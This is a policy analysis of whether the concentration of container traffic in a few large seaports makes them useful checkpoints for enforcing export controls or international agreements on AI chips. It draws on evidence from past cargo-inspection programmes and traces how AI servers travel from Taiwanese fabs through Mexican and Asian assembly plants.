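# Inspecting shipments of AI chips: whether the concentration of trade in a few ports shows where to check

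## Why ports attract inspection, and what the argument for AI chips claims

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running large AI models. The best-known ones, such as the H100, H200 and B200, come from the American company Nvidia. Most are shipped inside AI servers, computers that usually hold eight or more of the chips. Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the most capable AI chips from China through export controls, laws that forbid the sale of certain goods to certain countries or users, or require a license for it. Researchers have also studied international agreements that would restrict how countries use computing power, and a country that signed one would want to know whether the others were complying. In both cases officials may need an inspection point, a place where they can stop, examine and record goods in transit.

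Seaports are the usual model for where to inspect trade. A small number of them handle a large part of the world's container traffic, and governments already search them for drugs, weapons and nuclear material. If AI hardware also passed through a few places, a modest number of inspectors could see most of it.

### What a container port does

A container port moves standard steel boxes between ships and the land. Cranes lift the boxes off a ship and stack them in a yard, where customs officers can pull them aside, scan them or open them before a lorry, a train or another ship takes them onward. Ports measure container traffic in TEU, or twenty-foot equivalent units, with a twenty-foot box counting as one and a forty-foot box as two. Container ports handle more than 80% of the world's non-bulk merchandise (roughly, everything except cargoes like oil, ore and grain), according to DNV's *New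 global report ranks top container ports worldwide*. That share may not hold for a product as small and expensive as a chip.

The Geography of Transport Systems' *World's Major Container Ports, 2020* distinguishes gateway ports, which serve a large manufacturing or consuming region behind them, from hubs, where containers change ships. Los Angeles and Rotterdam are gateways, while Singapore and Dubai are hubs whose main business is transshipment, the movement of goods through an intermediate country or port on the way to another destination. Transshipment made up more than three quarters of Singapore's containers in 2024, according to Trans.info's *The world's top container ports show why Europe feels disruption differently*. Inspectors at a gateway check goods entering or leaving their own country, whereas much of the cargo at a hub has both a foreign sender and a foreign recipient. Some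 of that cargo sits in a free trade zone, an area of a port or airport where firms can store and re-export goods under lighter customs rules.

### How concentrated the traffic is

The ten largest container ports handled 32.8% of world throughput in 2023, and the fifty largest handled 64.8%, according to Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Global Hierarchy of Container Ports*. The 25 largest handled 49.8% in 2022, according to the same source's *World’s Major Container Ports, 2022*.

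The figures for 2025 are close to these. In a table of the fifty largest ports in Diario del Puerto's *Top Ten Shipping Companies 2026* (2026), the top ten add up to 319 million TEU and the top 25 to 483 million. The consultancy Drewry puts the world total for that year at 994 million TEU, as reported in India Seatrade News' *Global Terminal Operators Outpace Port Market Growth in 2025* (2026). On those figures, the top ten handled about 32% of world traffic and the top 25 about 49%. DynaLiners' higher estimate of the world total, 1.012 billion TEU, would make both shares slightly smaller, as reported in India Seatrade News' *Global Container Port Throughput Crosses 1 Billion TEU in 2025* (2026). DynaLiners also found that traffic at ports handling less than one million TEU a year rose 21% in 2025, compared with 6% at the 171 larger ports.

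A "port" in the rankings is often several places. According to *Port Economics, Management and Policy*, Shenzhen consists of large separate facilities, such as Yantian, Chiwan and Shekou, which serve different inland regions. An authority covering the ten largest ports would therefore have to staff many more than ten sites.

The other caution is that throughput counts handlings, and ports handle the same box more than once. A container that sails from Shanghai to Hamburg and changes ships in Singapore is counted four times, once in Shanghai, twice in Singapore and once in Hamburg. An inspecting authority needs to know coverage, the share of a flow that passes at least one inspection point. Suppose every box sailed directly from one port to another, and inspectors stood in the 25 ports with 49% of all handlings. If those ports traded only among themselves, 49% of boxes would pass an inspection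 point, and each would pass one at both ends. If every box that used one of the 25 had its other end at a port outside the group, coverage would be 98%. Coverage of real trade lies somewhere between, and transshipment makes it harder to estimate, because a box that changes ships adds to a hub's throughput without being a new box.

### Busy is not the same as unavoidable

All of this describes the routes that shippers choose when they have no reason to hide. Ports outside the top 25 handle about half the traffic, and shippers who want to avoid inspection can use them. A chokepoint is a place that goods cannot avoid, or can avoid only at high cost. Concentration, the share of a flow handled by the few largest places, is evidence of a chokepoint only if something other than convenience keeps the traffic there.

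Container trade stays concentrated in a few ports in large part because of the economics of big ships. Kuehne+Nagel's *How Asia rewrote the container port rankings in the 21st century*, which reproduces an analysis from the shipping newspaper Lloyd's List, describes how vessels grew from a few thousand TEU to more than 24,000, and how shipping lines then limited their calls to ports that could take such ships. Smaller ships carry the containers onward. This saves money on ordinary cargo, but a shipper with a special reason to use another port can usually do so. Hong Kong was the world's busiest container port in 2000 and handled more than 23 million TEU in 2010. As Shenzhen and Guangzhou expanded nearby, cargo bypassed Hong Kong, and by 2025 it had fallen to fourteenth place with just under 13 million.

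The liner shipping connectivity index published by UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD) is a measure of how much choice shippers have. It rates how well scheduled container services link a port to the rest of the world. According to Port Economics, Management and Policy, the ten largest ports handle almost a third of the throughput but have less than 15% of the connectivity. Smaller ports are therefore much better connected than their traffic would suggest.

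Straits and canals are closer to true chokepoints than ports are, because the shape of the land forces ships through them. The war in the Gulf in 2026 showed the difference. Jebel Ali, the port of Dubai, was the ninth largest in the world in 2025, and ships can reach it only through the Strait of Hormuz. When the strait closed, Jebel Ali's traffic fell by more than 90%, to 374,000 TEU in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the analysts Alphaliner in The Maritime Executive's *Ningbo-Zhoushan Tops Singapore as World’s Second Busiest Container Port* (2026). Many shippers could still use other ports. Hussain (2026), in *‘We will not stop’*, reported that cargo owners were turning to Duqm, Salalah and Sohar in Oman, while the Emirates planned to expand their own ports on the outer coast.

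Ships can avoid even a strait or canal by taking a longer route. Schuler (2026) reported in *UNCTAD Forecasts Zero Growth in Global Maritime Trade in 2026* that ships avoiding the Red Sea and the Suez Canal go round the Cape of Good Hope, which has lengthened the average voyage between Asia and Europe by about 30%. Spot freight rates for containers more than doubled between January and August 2026, but UNCTAD still expected container trade to grow by 3.3% over the year. New routes also take time to build up, since a port needs roads, warehouses and customs staff. "You cannot pour concrete at the speed of a crisis," the head of the port operator Gulftainer told Gokulan (2026), in *Hormuz crisis is testing the world's trade routes*. These limits matter when a closed strait diverts millions of containers at once, but someone moving a few crates of servers needs only space on an existing service.

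### The US controls on AI chips

The American controls date from 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers them, announced a rule to restrict China's ability to obtain advanced computing chips (*The United States Announces Export Controls*, 2023). An update in October 2023 closed loopholes and extended the licensing requirement to more than 40 jurisdictions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Access Partnership's *Access Alert* noted that these included countries that buyers had used for diversion, the sending of goods to a user or country other than the authorised or declared one. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, but in May the Trump administration announced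 that it would not enforce it. Policy towards China then loosened. According to the law firm Pillsbury, in January 2026 BIS began to review licence applications for H200-class chips case by case instead of presuming that it would deny them, after the president had announced that sales could go ahead for a 25% fee to the government. The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule and, citing the risk of diversion, requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying companies headquartered in the United States. It also requires a licence when an exporter knows that the chips will serve a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered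 in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026) said the aim was to bring the treatment of remote access into line with the existing controls on physical shipment.

Four of the world's twenty busiest container ports are in three of the five newly listed countries: Singapore, Port Klang and Tanjung Pelepas in Malaysia, and Laem Chabang in Thailand. This overlap is not evidence that AI servers reach those countries by sea, though it makes the comparison with ports tempting.

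### Two reasons to inspect

An inspection could help one country enforce its own export controls. Inspectors would then have to find the unlawful shipments among a much larger number of lawful ones, against the senders' wishes and often in a country that has no such law. Even partial success would help, because each server that officials seize is one that the barred buyer does not get.

Inspecting shipments could also help verify an agreement between countries. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to enforce such agreements, describes an approach based on a compute threshold, a quantity of computing power above which a violation becomes possible. The parties would have to specify which types of chip to track and verify that nobody was using any computing power above the threshold to break the agreement. Lawful shipments would matter as much as unlawful ones, because inspectors would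 be keeping a running total. To add up different chips, they would need a common unit, such as the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100. American regulators use a measure called total processing performance, on which an H100 rates about 15,800. The November 2026 rule sets its limit for remote access at 12 million, or roughly 760 H100s.

The two purposes require very different levels of accuracy. Suppose a country imports a million H100-equivalents a year under an agreement with a threshold of 10,000. Inspectors who recorded 99% of those imports would be doing remarkably well by the standards of export enforcement, but they would still miss 10,000 in a single year, enough to reach the threshold.

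Inspection in transit would be only one part of such a system. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists several others, including inspection of chip factories, with audits of their inventories, and a chain of custody in which firms document every transfer and period of storage along the supply chain. It also considers shared export controls that would in effect require a licence from an international authority, but says these seem difficult to make robust against a country that later decides to break the agreement.

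### The argument from ports, in five premises

The case for treating AI hardware like port cargo is seldom spelled out in full. It rests on five premises:

1. Most of the flow passes through a few places.
2. Going round those places is costly.
3. Inspectors can recognise the goods.
4. Someone at those places has the power and the motive to stop them.
5. What inspectors learn there answers the question at issue, which for AI chips is usually where the chips end up.

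Each of these claims needs its own test, since evidence for one is rarely evidence for another. The port statistics show how concentrated trade is overall, but they include goods such as furniture, tyres and refrigerators. Testing whether trade in AI hardware is concentrated means tracing the routes that hardware takes. The cost of a detour has to be compared with the value of the cargo and the profit from getting it through. A 30% longer voyage is a serious expense for a container of garden chairs, but a much smaller one relative to the value of a container of AI chips.

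Recognizing smuggled AI chips is a different problem from recognizing most contraband. Cocaine is illegal in nearly every port in the world, whoever receives it, but one of two identical AI servers can be legal and the other illegal, depending on the buyer. Customs forms are of limited help because they classify goods by HS code, an international product number, and many AI servers fall under 8471.50 or 8471.80, which also cover ordinary computer equipment.

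Six of the ten largest container ports are in China, the main target of the American controls, and American officials have no authority to open containers there. An agreement signed by China might change that. *How to Catch a GPU* assesses technical feasibility and leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions.

The premise about what inspectors learn gets the least attention, perhaps because it is so often true at ports. An officer who finds a rifle in a container has found what the search was for, but finding an AI server shows only where it was on a certain day and what papers came with it. Analysts can also look for goods that went missing between two countries by comparing the exports one reports with the imports the other reports, a method called mirror statistics. But a server may change hands after it clears customs, and a customer abroad may rent its computing power without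 the machine moving.

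## What inspecting cargo at seaports has achieved

The most ambitious attempts to inspect container traffic date from the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001. American officials feared that terrorists would hide a nuclear weapon in a container bound for the United States, and the government set up several programmes to find one. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has reported on them for two decades. Its reports give details of where inspectors were stationed, how many containers they checked and what got in their way, but contain much less about what the inspections prevented. As of 2016 there was no known case of anyone using a container to carry a weapon of mass destruction, so officials had no successes or failures to count.

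American customs officers distinguish between screening, scanning and examining a container. Screening means checking the information about it, usually by computer. Scanning means passing it through a radiation detector, or through an X-ray or gamma-ray machine that produces an image of the contents. An examination can be an imaging scan or a physical search. A programme that screens all cargo may therefore open very little of it.

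### American officers at foreign ports

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) launched the Container Security Initiative in January 2002. The initiative posts American officers at foreign ports to identify suspicious containers before they are loaded onto ships. Grover (2016) described the procedure to Congress for the Government Accountability Office in *Maritime Security*. Carriers must send CBP their cargo manifests 24 hours before loading, and importers must add details such as the country of origin. A computer system compares this information with intelligence and law enforcement records and gives every shipment a risk score. CBP officers research the high-scoring shipments and ask the host country's customs service to examine the containers that still worry them.

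The officers depend on the host government to examine containers. If it declines, they can issue a "do not load" order, which keeps the container off any ship bound for the United States, or flag the container for examination on arrival, according to GAO's *Maritime Cargo Security* (2025). The order gives the American side its bargaining power, because the host government cannot make the United States accept a container.

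CBP chose the first 23 ports largely by the number of containers they sent to the United States. The same focus on concentrated trade makes ports attractive for inspecting AI hardware. By 2007 the programme had 58 ports, which accounted for 85% of container traffic bound for the United States, according to *Container Security Initiative Ports*, an archived page from CBP's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). In April 2022 it had 61 ports, which accounted for 72% of the cargo shipped to the United States by volume, according to GAO's *Maritime Cargo Security* (2022). The two percentages may not measure quite the same thing, but on either figure a few dozen ports cover most of the flow.

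Very few of the containers passing through those ports get a closer look. Grover reported that about 11.6 million container shipments a year arrived in the United States between fiscal years 2009 and 2013, and that the computer system rated fewer than 1% of them high-risk. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) evidently used a broader count. Its *Scanning and Imaging Shipping Containers Overseas* (2016) found that CBP treated about 5% of incoming seaborne containers as high-risk and took images of them. CBP also relies on a list of more than 10,000 trusted companies, which accept checks on their security practices in return for fewer examinations. These companies account for about half of imports.

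The initiative has done well by its own measures. In its early years, 35% of shipments from participating ports went unscreened because of a staff shortage, according to a GAO study reported by FleetOwner. By 2009, officers were screening all of them. Host countries carried out 93% of the examinations CBP requested in fiscal year 2009 and 98% in 2012, according to GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2013). Meanwhile, CBP cut the number of officers abroad from 153 to 77, because staff in Virginia could read the shipping data just as well and foreign customs services could send the images electronically.

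The choice of ports was less successful. In 2009 CBP and the Department of Energy built a model that ranked foreign ports by risk, using threats in the country, shipping routes and the number of high-risk shipments. CBP never used it. GAO applied the model to cargo data for 2012 and found that only 27 of the initiative's ports were among the 50 riskiest, and that 12 were outside the top 100. CBP was absent from 15 of the top 50 because the host government would not cooperate with requests for examinations or could not reach an agreement with the United States. Moving officers was also hard. CBP estimated that it would take about a year to close a post and two or more to open another, and it worried about offending the country it left.

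Volume was therefore a poor guide to risk, and the places where inspection would have been most useful often refused it. A port can be "higher-risk" in the model without ever having shipped anything dangerous, and CBP told GAO that some of the rankings were out of date by 2013, so these findings are weaker than they first appear. They are still a reason for caution about choosing inspection points from a list of the busiest ports.

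Countries that agree to take part still limit what American officers can do. Of the six participating countries that GAO's auditors visited, four generally let the officers request inspections only of containers suspected of holding weapons of mass destruction, and only two let them look for other contraband, such as drugs. One country prohibited by law the sending of scanned images to anyone but its own customs officials, so CBP had to keep staff at each participating port there to view them.

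Inspectors can also lose access to a port. GAO reported in 2022 that American officers had left Shanghai in April 2021 and Shenzhen in October 2021, and that visa restrictions had kept CBP from replacing them. Examinations at Dubai stopped from October 2019 to June 2021. At the Malaysian ports of Klang and Tanjung Pelepas, they stopped in April 2020 because of the pandemic. They resumed at Klang in May 2022 but had not resumed at Tanjung Pelepas a month later. CBP kept screening shipping data remotely, and it arranged for cargo from the two Chinese ports to be examined on arrival in the United States. It could do this because the cargo was coming to its own territory. An inspector interested in goods travelling from Malaysia to China would have had no later opportunity to examine them.

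It is unclear whether all this has made the country safer. GAO concluded in 2025 that DHS had not fully assessed the effectiveness of its approach to securing ships and cargo, and that the agencies responsible had no measurable goals to judge it by. CBP had examined the vast majority of high-risk shipments, according to Grover, but its data were too inaccurate to show exactly how many, and officers applied the rules on waivers inconsistently. The port of Houston examined a smaller share. DHS OIG (2015), a review by the department's inspector general, looked at 7,192 high-risk shipments from fiscal year 2013 and found that the port had left nearly 60% of them unexamined, because they fell under a standard exception or because the port director had waived the requirement.

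### The law that every container must be scanned abroad

Some members of Congress thought that choosing containers by risk score was too unreliable. In 2006 Congress ordered a trial of complete scanning at foreign ports, and in 2007, before the trial had produced results, it made complete scanning mandatory. The U.S. Code's *Screening and scanning of cargo containers* bars any container from entering the United States unless it has been scanned with both a radiation detector and an imaging machine at a foreign port before loading. The rule was to apply from July 2012.

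The trial took place at Busan in South Korea, Puerto Cortés in Honduras, Qasim in Pakistan, Salalah in Oman, Southampton in England, and Hong Kong. Equipment broke down, some images were too poor to use, and staff had safety concerns. Containers that arrived by rail or from another ship were especially hard to scan. Containers that arrive by road pass through a gate, where they can be scanned, but those that change ships may never leave the quayside. This is a major problem at hubs such as Singapore, where many containers change ships.

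Only Qasim managed to scan all of its containers bound for the United States. *Scanning for Common Sense*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposed the law, pointed out that Qasim was a low-volume port and that the trial had raised serious questions about cost and delay at larger ones. GAO's findings support this view. By 2022 all the other trial ports had gone back to examining selected containers, and CBP ran the Qasim trial remotely from the United States.

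DHS can postpone the deadline by two years at a time if it certifies that at least two of six conditions hold. These include a false alarm rate that is too high, a port without space for the equipment, and a significant effect on the flow of trade. The department did so in 2012, 2014 and 2016. It justified the first extension by citing harm to trade and the lack of room at foreign ports, according to FreightWaves' *DHS waives deadline for 100% box scans*. By 2014 the Secretary of Homeland Security was telling Congress that full compliance was "highly improbable, hugely expensive" even in the long term. Congress has never repealed the requirement, but in 2018 it told the department to ask for proposals on better scanning at American ports, which is much closer to what CBP was already doing.

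For years nobody knew what complete scanning would cost. GAO complained in 2009 that CBP had made no full estimate and had not compared costs with benefits, and CBP answered that it had no money for such a study. CBO eventually supplied the figures in 2016, for about 12 million containers a year:

| What CBP or its partners would do | Containers imaged | Cost over ten years (2015 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
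| Continue current practice at US ports | about 5% | $1.3 billion |
| Double the imaging rate at US ports | about 10% | $1–2 billion more |
| Image containers at the 32 busiest US ports | 99.7% | $4–7 billion |
| Image containers at all 74 US ports that receive them | 100% | $4–8 billion more |
| Scan and image at the 121 busiest foreign ports | 100%, after 3% change route | $12–22 billion |
| Scan and image at all 453 foreign ports | 100% | $22–32 billion |

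These estimates provide the best evidence for using the concentration of trade to choose where to inspect. About a quarter of the foreign ports, 121 in all, load 97% of the containers, and leaving out the other 332 would save roughly $10 billion, or between a third and nearly half of the cost. The remaining 3% of containers would have to travel through one of the 121 equipped ports, which shippers would accept because they would otherwise lose access to the American market. The chokepoint therefore depends on a legal rule about what may enter the country. Without that rule, the 332 unequipped ports would be an obvious way to avoid inspection.

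By the same estimates, imaging every container on arrival would cost a fraction of doing it abroad, and it would need nobody's permission. CBO thought that scanning abroad might require the consent of more than 100 countries and hundreds of port operators. Some of them might ask the United States to scan its own exports in return, which could roughly double the cost. For most cargo, inspection on arrival is soon enough. The argument for scanning abroad anyway was specific to nuclear weapons, which can do their damage in the port before anyone has looked inside the container.

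The direct cost of scanning a container abroad is $80 to $220, which is modest compared with the value of most cargo. Delay was a harder problem, because a port that handles thousands of containers a day has little room to hold them. CBO also questioned how much scanning would improve safety. Smugglers could still use lorries and trains from Mexico or Canada, tunnels, private yachts, other kinds of ship or aircraft, and those routes would become more attractive once every container was scanned.

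### Radiation detectors in the world's ports

Much nuclear material gives off radiation, which makes a cheaper and faster test possible. A radiation portal monitor is a pair of tall detectors, one on each side of a lane. A lorry drives between them with its container, and an alarm goes off if the reading is too high. Inspectors don't have to choose the container in advance, read its papers or open its doors. This let the United States scan almost all of its seaborne imports at home, even though scanning them abroad proved impossible. By August 2014, more than 99% of arriving containers passed through the 388 monitors at its seaports.

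The Megaports Initiative, which the Department of Energy began in 2003, put the same detectors in foreign ports. The United States paid for the equipment and trained local staff to scan containers entering and leaving the port, whatever their destination. It maintained the equipment for about three years and then transferred it to the host, according to GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2012). This arrangement was better for hosts than the Container Security Initiative because their own officers ran the equipment, which protected their trade as well as America's.

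In 2005 GAO found that the department had had limited success in starting work at seaports. Some of the obstacles were physical. GAO's *Preventing Nuclear Smuggling* described how port layouts and the way terminals stacked containers made it hard to place the detectors, and how high winds and sea spray could affect their performance and lifespan. By the end of 2011 the department had spent about $850 million, and by August 2012 it had completed 42 of 100 planned projects. That is about $20 million per completed port, although part of the money went to work still under way. The government then proposed to cut the programme's budget by about 85%, and officials turned from equipping new ports to keeping the existing detectors running.

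Radiation detection has two well-known weaknesses. The first is that some harmless cargo, such as certain ceramic tiles, is slightly radioactive and sets off false alarms, which take up officers' time. CBP has added machine learning programs to at least 60 of its monitors, and officials at one port said the programs had cut these alarms tenfold, according to HSToday. The second is that a smuggler can block the radiation by wrapping the material in something dense. Dense shielding shows up in an X-ray image, which is why the scanning law required an imaging machine as well as a detector.

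Megaports and the American monitors come closest to inspecting everything at a port. They test nearly every container and hardly slow trade. This is possible because radioactive material emits a signal they can detect. Without such a signal, inspectors have to rely on imaging machines and risk scores, and they check about one container in twenty.

### Checking the ship itself

Port state control is older than any of these programmes and has a different purpose. Under international conventions, a country may inspect foreign ships in its ports to check that they meet the rules on safety, pollution and security. Inspectors board the ship, check its certificates and walk through it to examine equipment such as that used for navigation and firefighting. If they find the ship seriously below standard, they can detain it until the owner makes repairs.

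The US Coast Guard carried out 8,278 of these examinations in 2023, while vessels made 81,854 calls at American ports, according to GAO. That is about one examination for every ten calls, a much higher rate than for customs searches of containers. Because the same ships keep coming back, the share of ships inspected in a year can be higher than one in ten. If inspectors picked one call in ten at random, a ship that called ten times in a year would have about a 65% chance of at least one inspection. The Coast Guard instead gives each ship points based on its owner, its flag, the body that certifies its security and its record in earlier inspections, and spends less time on ships with low scores.

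Other countries extend the system by sharing inspection results. Under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding of 1982, more than twenty maritime authorities in Europe and the North Atlantic coordinate their inspections and keep common records, and the Tokyo Memorandum does something similar in Asia and the Pacific. A ship that is detained repeatedly can lose access to all the ports in the Paris group. An owner therefore gains little by avoiding a strict port if the next port has the same rules and can see the same records.

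The Coast Guard also uses access to American ports to put pressure on foreign ports. Its officials visit foreign ports to see how well they guard against terrorism. Ships arriving in the United States that recently called in a country with inadequate protection must show inspectors evidence that they took extra precautions there, such as posting guards at every entrance to the vessel. In October 2024 this requirement applied to 21 countries. The Coast Guard has no authority in those countries, but shipowners who want to trade with the United States have a reason to comply.

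Port state control works because its rules are about the ship itself. A ship is too large to hide, has a permanent identity and a known owner, and has to enter ports to earn money. Inspectors can see its defects on board. A container has hardly any of these properties. It is one of thousands on the same vessel, and the company responsible for its contents may have been formed last month. GAO noted in 2013 that port state control does not directly affect container security. The success of port state control is therefore weak evidence that ports are good places to find hidden goods, though it is strong evidence that countries can enforce common rules by controlling access to their ports.

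### Cocaine in Antwerp and Rotterdam

The search for cocaine in northern Europe is closer to the problem of smuggled goods, because officers are looking for something small and valuable that emits no signal, within a very large volume of lawful trade. Antwerp and Rotterdam are the two largest container ports in Europe and have long been main entry points for South American cocaine. Traffickers hide it among ordinary cargo, such as bananas, and often pay port workers to help them retrieve it. Press reports have usually said that officers scan one or two percent of containers at Antwerp. Belgium has been buying more scanners and aims to check every container from the Latin American ports it considers high-risk.

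Belgian customs seized about 116 tonnes of cocaine at Antwerp in 2023, a record, and about 44 tonnes in 2024. Dutch seizures, mostly in Rotterdam in both years, fell from almost 60 tonnes to about 38. Tighter controls may have driven traffickers elsewhere. The European Union's drugs agency warned in 2024 that criminal groups were increasingly using smaller ports, and Sweden and Norway both reported record seizures in 2023. Smaller ports tend to have fewer scanners and less experienced officers.

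But big ports remained useful to traffickers. In October 2024 Spanish police found 13 tonnes of cocaine in a single container of bananas at Algeciras, one of the busiest ports in the Mediterranean. Traffickers like busy ports because they have direct services from Latin America, refrigerated cargo and many other containers. Some groups now avoid ports by dropping cocaine at sea for small boats to collect. Others use the same routes but hide the drug differently, for instance by mixing it chemically into another material.

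Seizure figures don't show which of these explanations matters most, because seizures depend on both how much cocaine arrives and what share of it officers catch. If officers caught a tenth of the cocaine in 2023, about 1,160 tonnes came through Antwerp that year. The 44 tonnes seized in 2024 could then mean that traffic fell to 440 tonnes and officers still caught a tenth, or that traffic stayed the same and they caught less than 4%. Similarly, a rise in seizures at small ports may mean that more cocaine is arriving or only that officers have started looking for it. Some displacement has probably taken place, but nobody has good evidence of how much.

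Cocaine sells in Europe for several times what it costs in South America, so a trafficker can lose many shipments and still make money. If officers check 2% of containers at random, a group that sends ten containers of cocaine has an 18% chance of losing at least one, and when it does, the other nine usually get through. Customs services rely on intelligence because good intelligence considerably raises the chance of finding drugs. Traffickers can also switch to another port, which costs little compared with the value of the drugs, and they do not mind a few days' delay. In these circumstances, seizures take drugs off the market and give the police evidence against the people behind the shipments, but they leave the route open.

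### What successful inspection has depended on

Every programme that achieved high coverage had the power to refuse entry. The United States can turn away a container or a ship, and shippers, carriers and even foreign governments change their behaviour to avoid that. This power is much weaker over goods going out or passing between two other countries, and American practice reflects this. CBO noted that, as of 2016, CBP did not routinely scan or image containers leaving the United States. A programme that checks exports needs some other hold over the shipper, such as a licence the exporter wants to keep, or a host government with its own reasons to help. The Container Security Initiative had willing hosts in most places, but where it did not, CBP could do little short of refusing the cargo.

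Inspectors also need a test that suits the volume of cargo. Radiation monitors can screen all of it because the test requires no decision and takes almost no time. Imaging requires an operator to interpret each picture, so it suits a selected few per cent of cargo, and its results depend on how well that cargo is selected. Port state control can rely on partial checks because ships return and inspectors can consult their past records, but someone who ships a forbidden cargo once, under a new company name, leaves no such record.

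The value of partial coverage depends on how much harm a single miss could do. Inspectors can tolerate missing one rusty lifeboat, and police can tolerate missing one load of cocaine, but missing one nuclear weapon could be catastrophic. That is why Congress asked for complete scanning and was reluctant to give up the idea after the trial. It is also why CBO's list of other routes was a problem for that plan, since a complete check at seaports would still leave the land and air routes open.

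Port inspections work only if using another route would cost a smuggler a lot relative to what he could gain. For a shipowner, giving up the ports of a whole region can mean giving up the business. For an ordinary importer, sending a container through one of CBO's 121 ports would be inconvenient but cheaper than losing the sale. A cocaine trafficker can change ports for a small part of the profit on one load. The number of ports in the inspection system matters less here than whether ports outside it can serve the same purpose.

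Finally, an agency needs a way to tell whether its inspections are working. In port state control, inspectors can count the defects they find and the ships they detain, and compare the totals from year to year. CBP had no known cases to learn from in its search for nuclear weapons, so it measured what it could, such as the share of shipments it screened and the share of requested examinations that hosts completed. Both were close to 100%, but neither could show whether a weapon would have got through. An agency can get closer to an answer by sending test shipments through its own controls, or by examining a random sample of the containers that its computer rated safe. Officers can use what they find in that sample to estimate what the rest of the system misses.

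## How AI chips and servers travel from factory to data centre

The inspection programmes at seaports all dealt with goods that cross a quayside in large numbers, but much AI hardware never passes through a seaport. Its route is easiest to see by following one rack from factory to data centre. A rack is a cabinet about the size of a refrigerator in which a manufacturer has installed and connected a stack of servers. Nvidia's best-known racks hold 72 of its AI chips.

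### Making the chip

Nvidia designs its processors but has no factory, so it orders them from TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, which prints the circuits onto discs of silicon called wafers. TSMC's share of the contract chipmaking market reached a record 72.5% in 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's August exports hit record high on AI-related demand* (2026). Its share is higher still for the most advanced AI chips, and most of the plants that make them are in Taiwan.

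The next step is advanced packaging, in which a plant cuts the wafer into separate processors and mounts each one beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a very fast memory that has to sit close to the processor. TSMC does much of this work, also mostly in Taiwan. Three firms make nearly all of the memory: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States.

Memory is therefore often the first important part of the rack to cross a border. Dimerco, which arranges freight for manufacturers, said that its traffic from South Korea to Taiwan had grown significantly because of memory and other components for AI servers, according to The STAT Trade Times' *Is AI boom redrawing the global air freight map?*. Chuang, in *AI boom fuels cargo surge at Taoyuan Airport's free trade zone*, reported that large volumes of this memory were arriving at Taoyuan, Taiwan's main international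 airport. The processor, however, can be fabricated and packaged without leaving Taiwan, so customs officers may not see it until it is exported, often inside a finished server.

Some chips take a longer route, as components also move between chip factories, testing and packaging firms in South-East Asia, and the Taiwanese companies that build servers. TSMC is also expanding in Arizona, where its actual and planned investment exceeds $265 billion, according to *Implications of Increasing Mexican Exports of AI Data Servers* (2026). The Arizona plants may eventually supply server factories in Mexico, though most of the chips those factories use still come from Asia. Customs officers would have no reason to inspect a chip that was made, packaged and installed entirely within the United States.

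### Building the server

An assembler mounts the packaged chips on circuit boards, adds general-purpose processors, networking equipment, power supplies and cooling, and tests the result. *Implications of Increasing Mexican Exports of AI Data Servers* gives an estimate that a rack contains at least 4,500 chips of all kinds, which can account for as much as 95% of its value. Assembly adds comparatively little value, so firms can move it to another country without moving the more expensive chip production.

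About half a dozen Taiwanese companies dominate this step, including Foxconn, Quanta, Inventec, Pegatron, and Wistron with its subsidiary Wiwynn. Taiwan's contract manufacturers account for 80 to 90% of the world's production of servers and notebook computers, according to Kelly's *Taiwan firms key to nearshoring and reshoring to support AI boom*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. These companies have many factories. Pegatron alone reportedly has five in Ciudad Juárez, the Mexican city across the river from El Paso. Inventec and Wiwynn also build servers there, Quanta builds them in Monterrey, and Foxconn has large operations in Chihuahua, the state that includes Ciudad Juárez. In October 2024 Foxconn announced a plant in Guadalajara, due to open in early 2026, that would be the largest in the world for assembling Nvidia's GB200, a module that combines AI chips with a general-purpose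 processor.

In Asia, firms assemble AI servers in Taiwan and increasingly in Vietnam, Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore, according to Inside Retail Asia. The November 2026 rule requires licences for Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore, among other countries. Because these three countries export servers as well as import them, a crate of AI servers at Penang or Bangkok may be an ordinary export from a local factory.

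The best figures on where finished servers come from cover US imports. Taiwan supplied 36% of US server imports in the first half of 2026 and Mexico 34.5%, according to the Mexican bank Banamex, as reported in Mexico News Daily's *Mexico in Numbers* (2026). Mexico's share was nearly 40% in the second quarter. China's share of US purchases of computer equipment fell from 60.4% in 2017 to 2% in the first half of 2026, so inspectors placed according to 2017 trade patterns would now cover very little of this trade.

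Server assembly may be moving again, this time to Texas. Foxconn, Inventec, Wistron and Pegatron all announced plans in 2025 to build AI servers there, and Wiwynn announced a $150 million plant in El Paso County. Kelly warns that firms do not always carry out such plans on the announced scale or schedule. If they do, more of the shipments from Mexico will be boards and other parts, and the servers will be finished in the United States. Mexico's exports of server boards and similar parts had already grown from about $2 billion in 2023 to $9.2 billion in 2025.

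### The road from Mexico

Racks assembled in Ciudad Juárez go to American customers by lorry. They can weigh more than two tonnes each, according to a Financial Times passage quoted in *Implications of Increasing Mexican Exports of AI Data Servers*, and the drive to most of the United States is manageable. The chips inside come from Asia, so they cross at least two borders before reaching the data centre.

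Mexico's exports under HS heading 8471, which covers computers and servers, more than doubled in a year to over $85 billion in 2025, according to Kelly. The heading includes laptops, but most of the value is in servers and other data centre equipment. S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Picture This* (2026) puts Mexico's exports of computer servers at $82.9 billion in the first half of 2026 alone. In the 12 months to June, 93.9% of server exports went to the United States. Computer equipment has overtaken cars as Mexico's largest export to the United States, according to eNCA's *AI boom lifts Mexico tech exports, complicating Trump trade goals* (2026).

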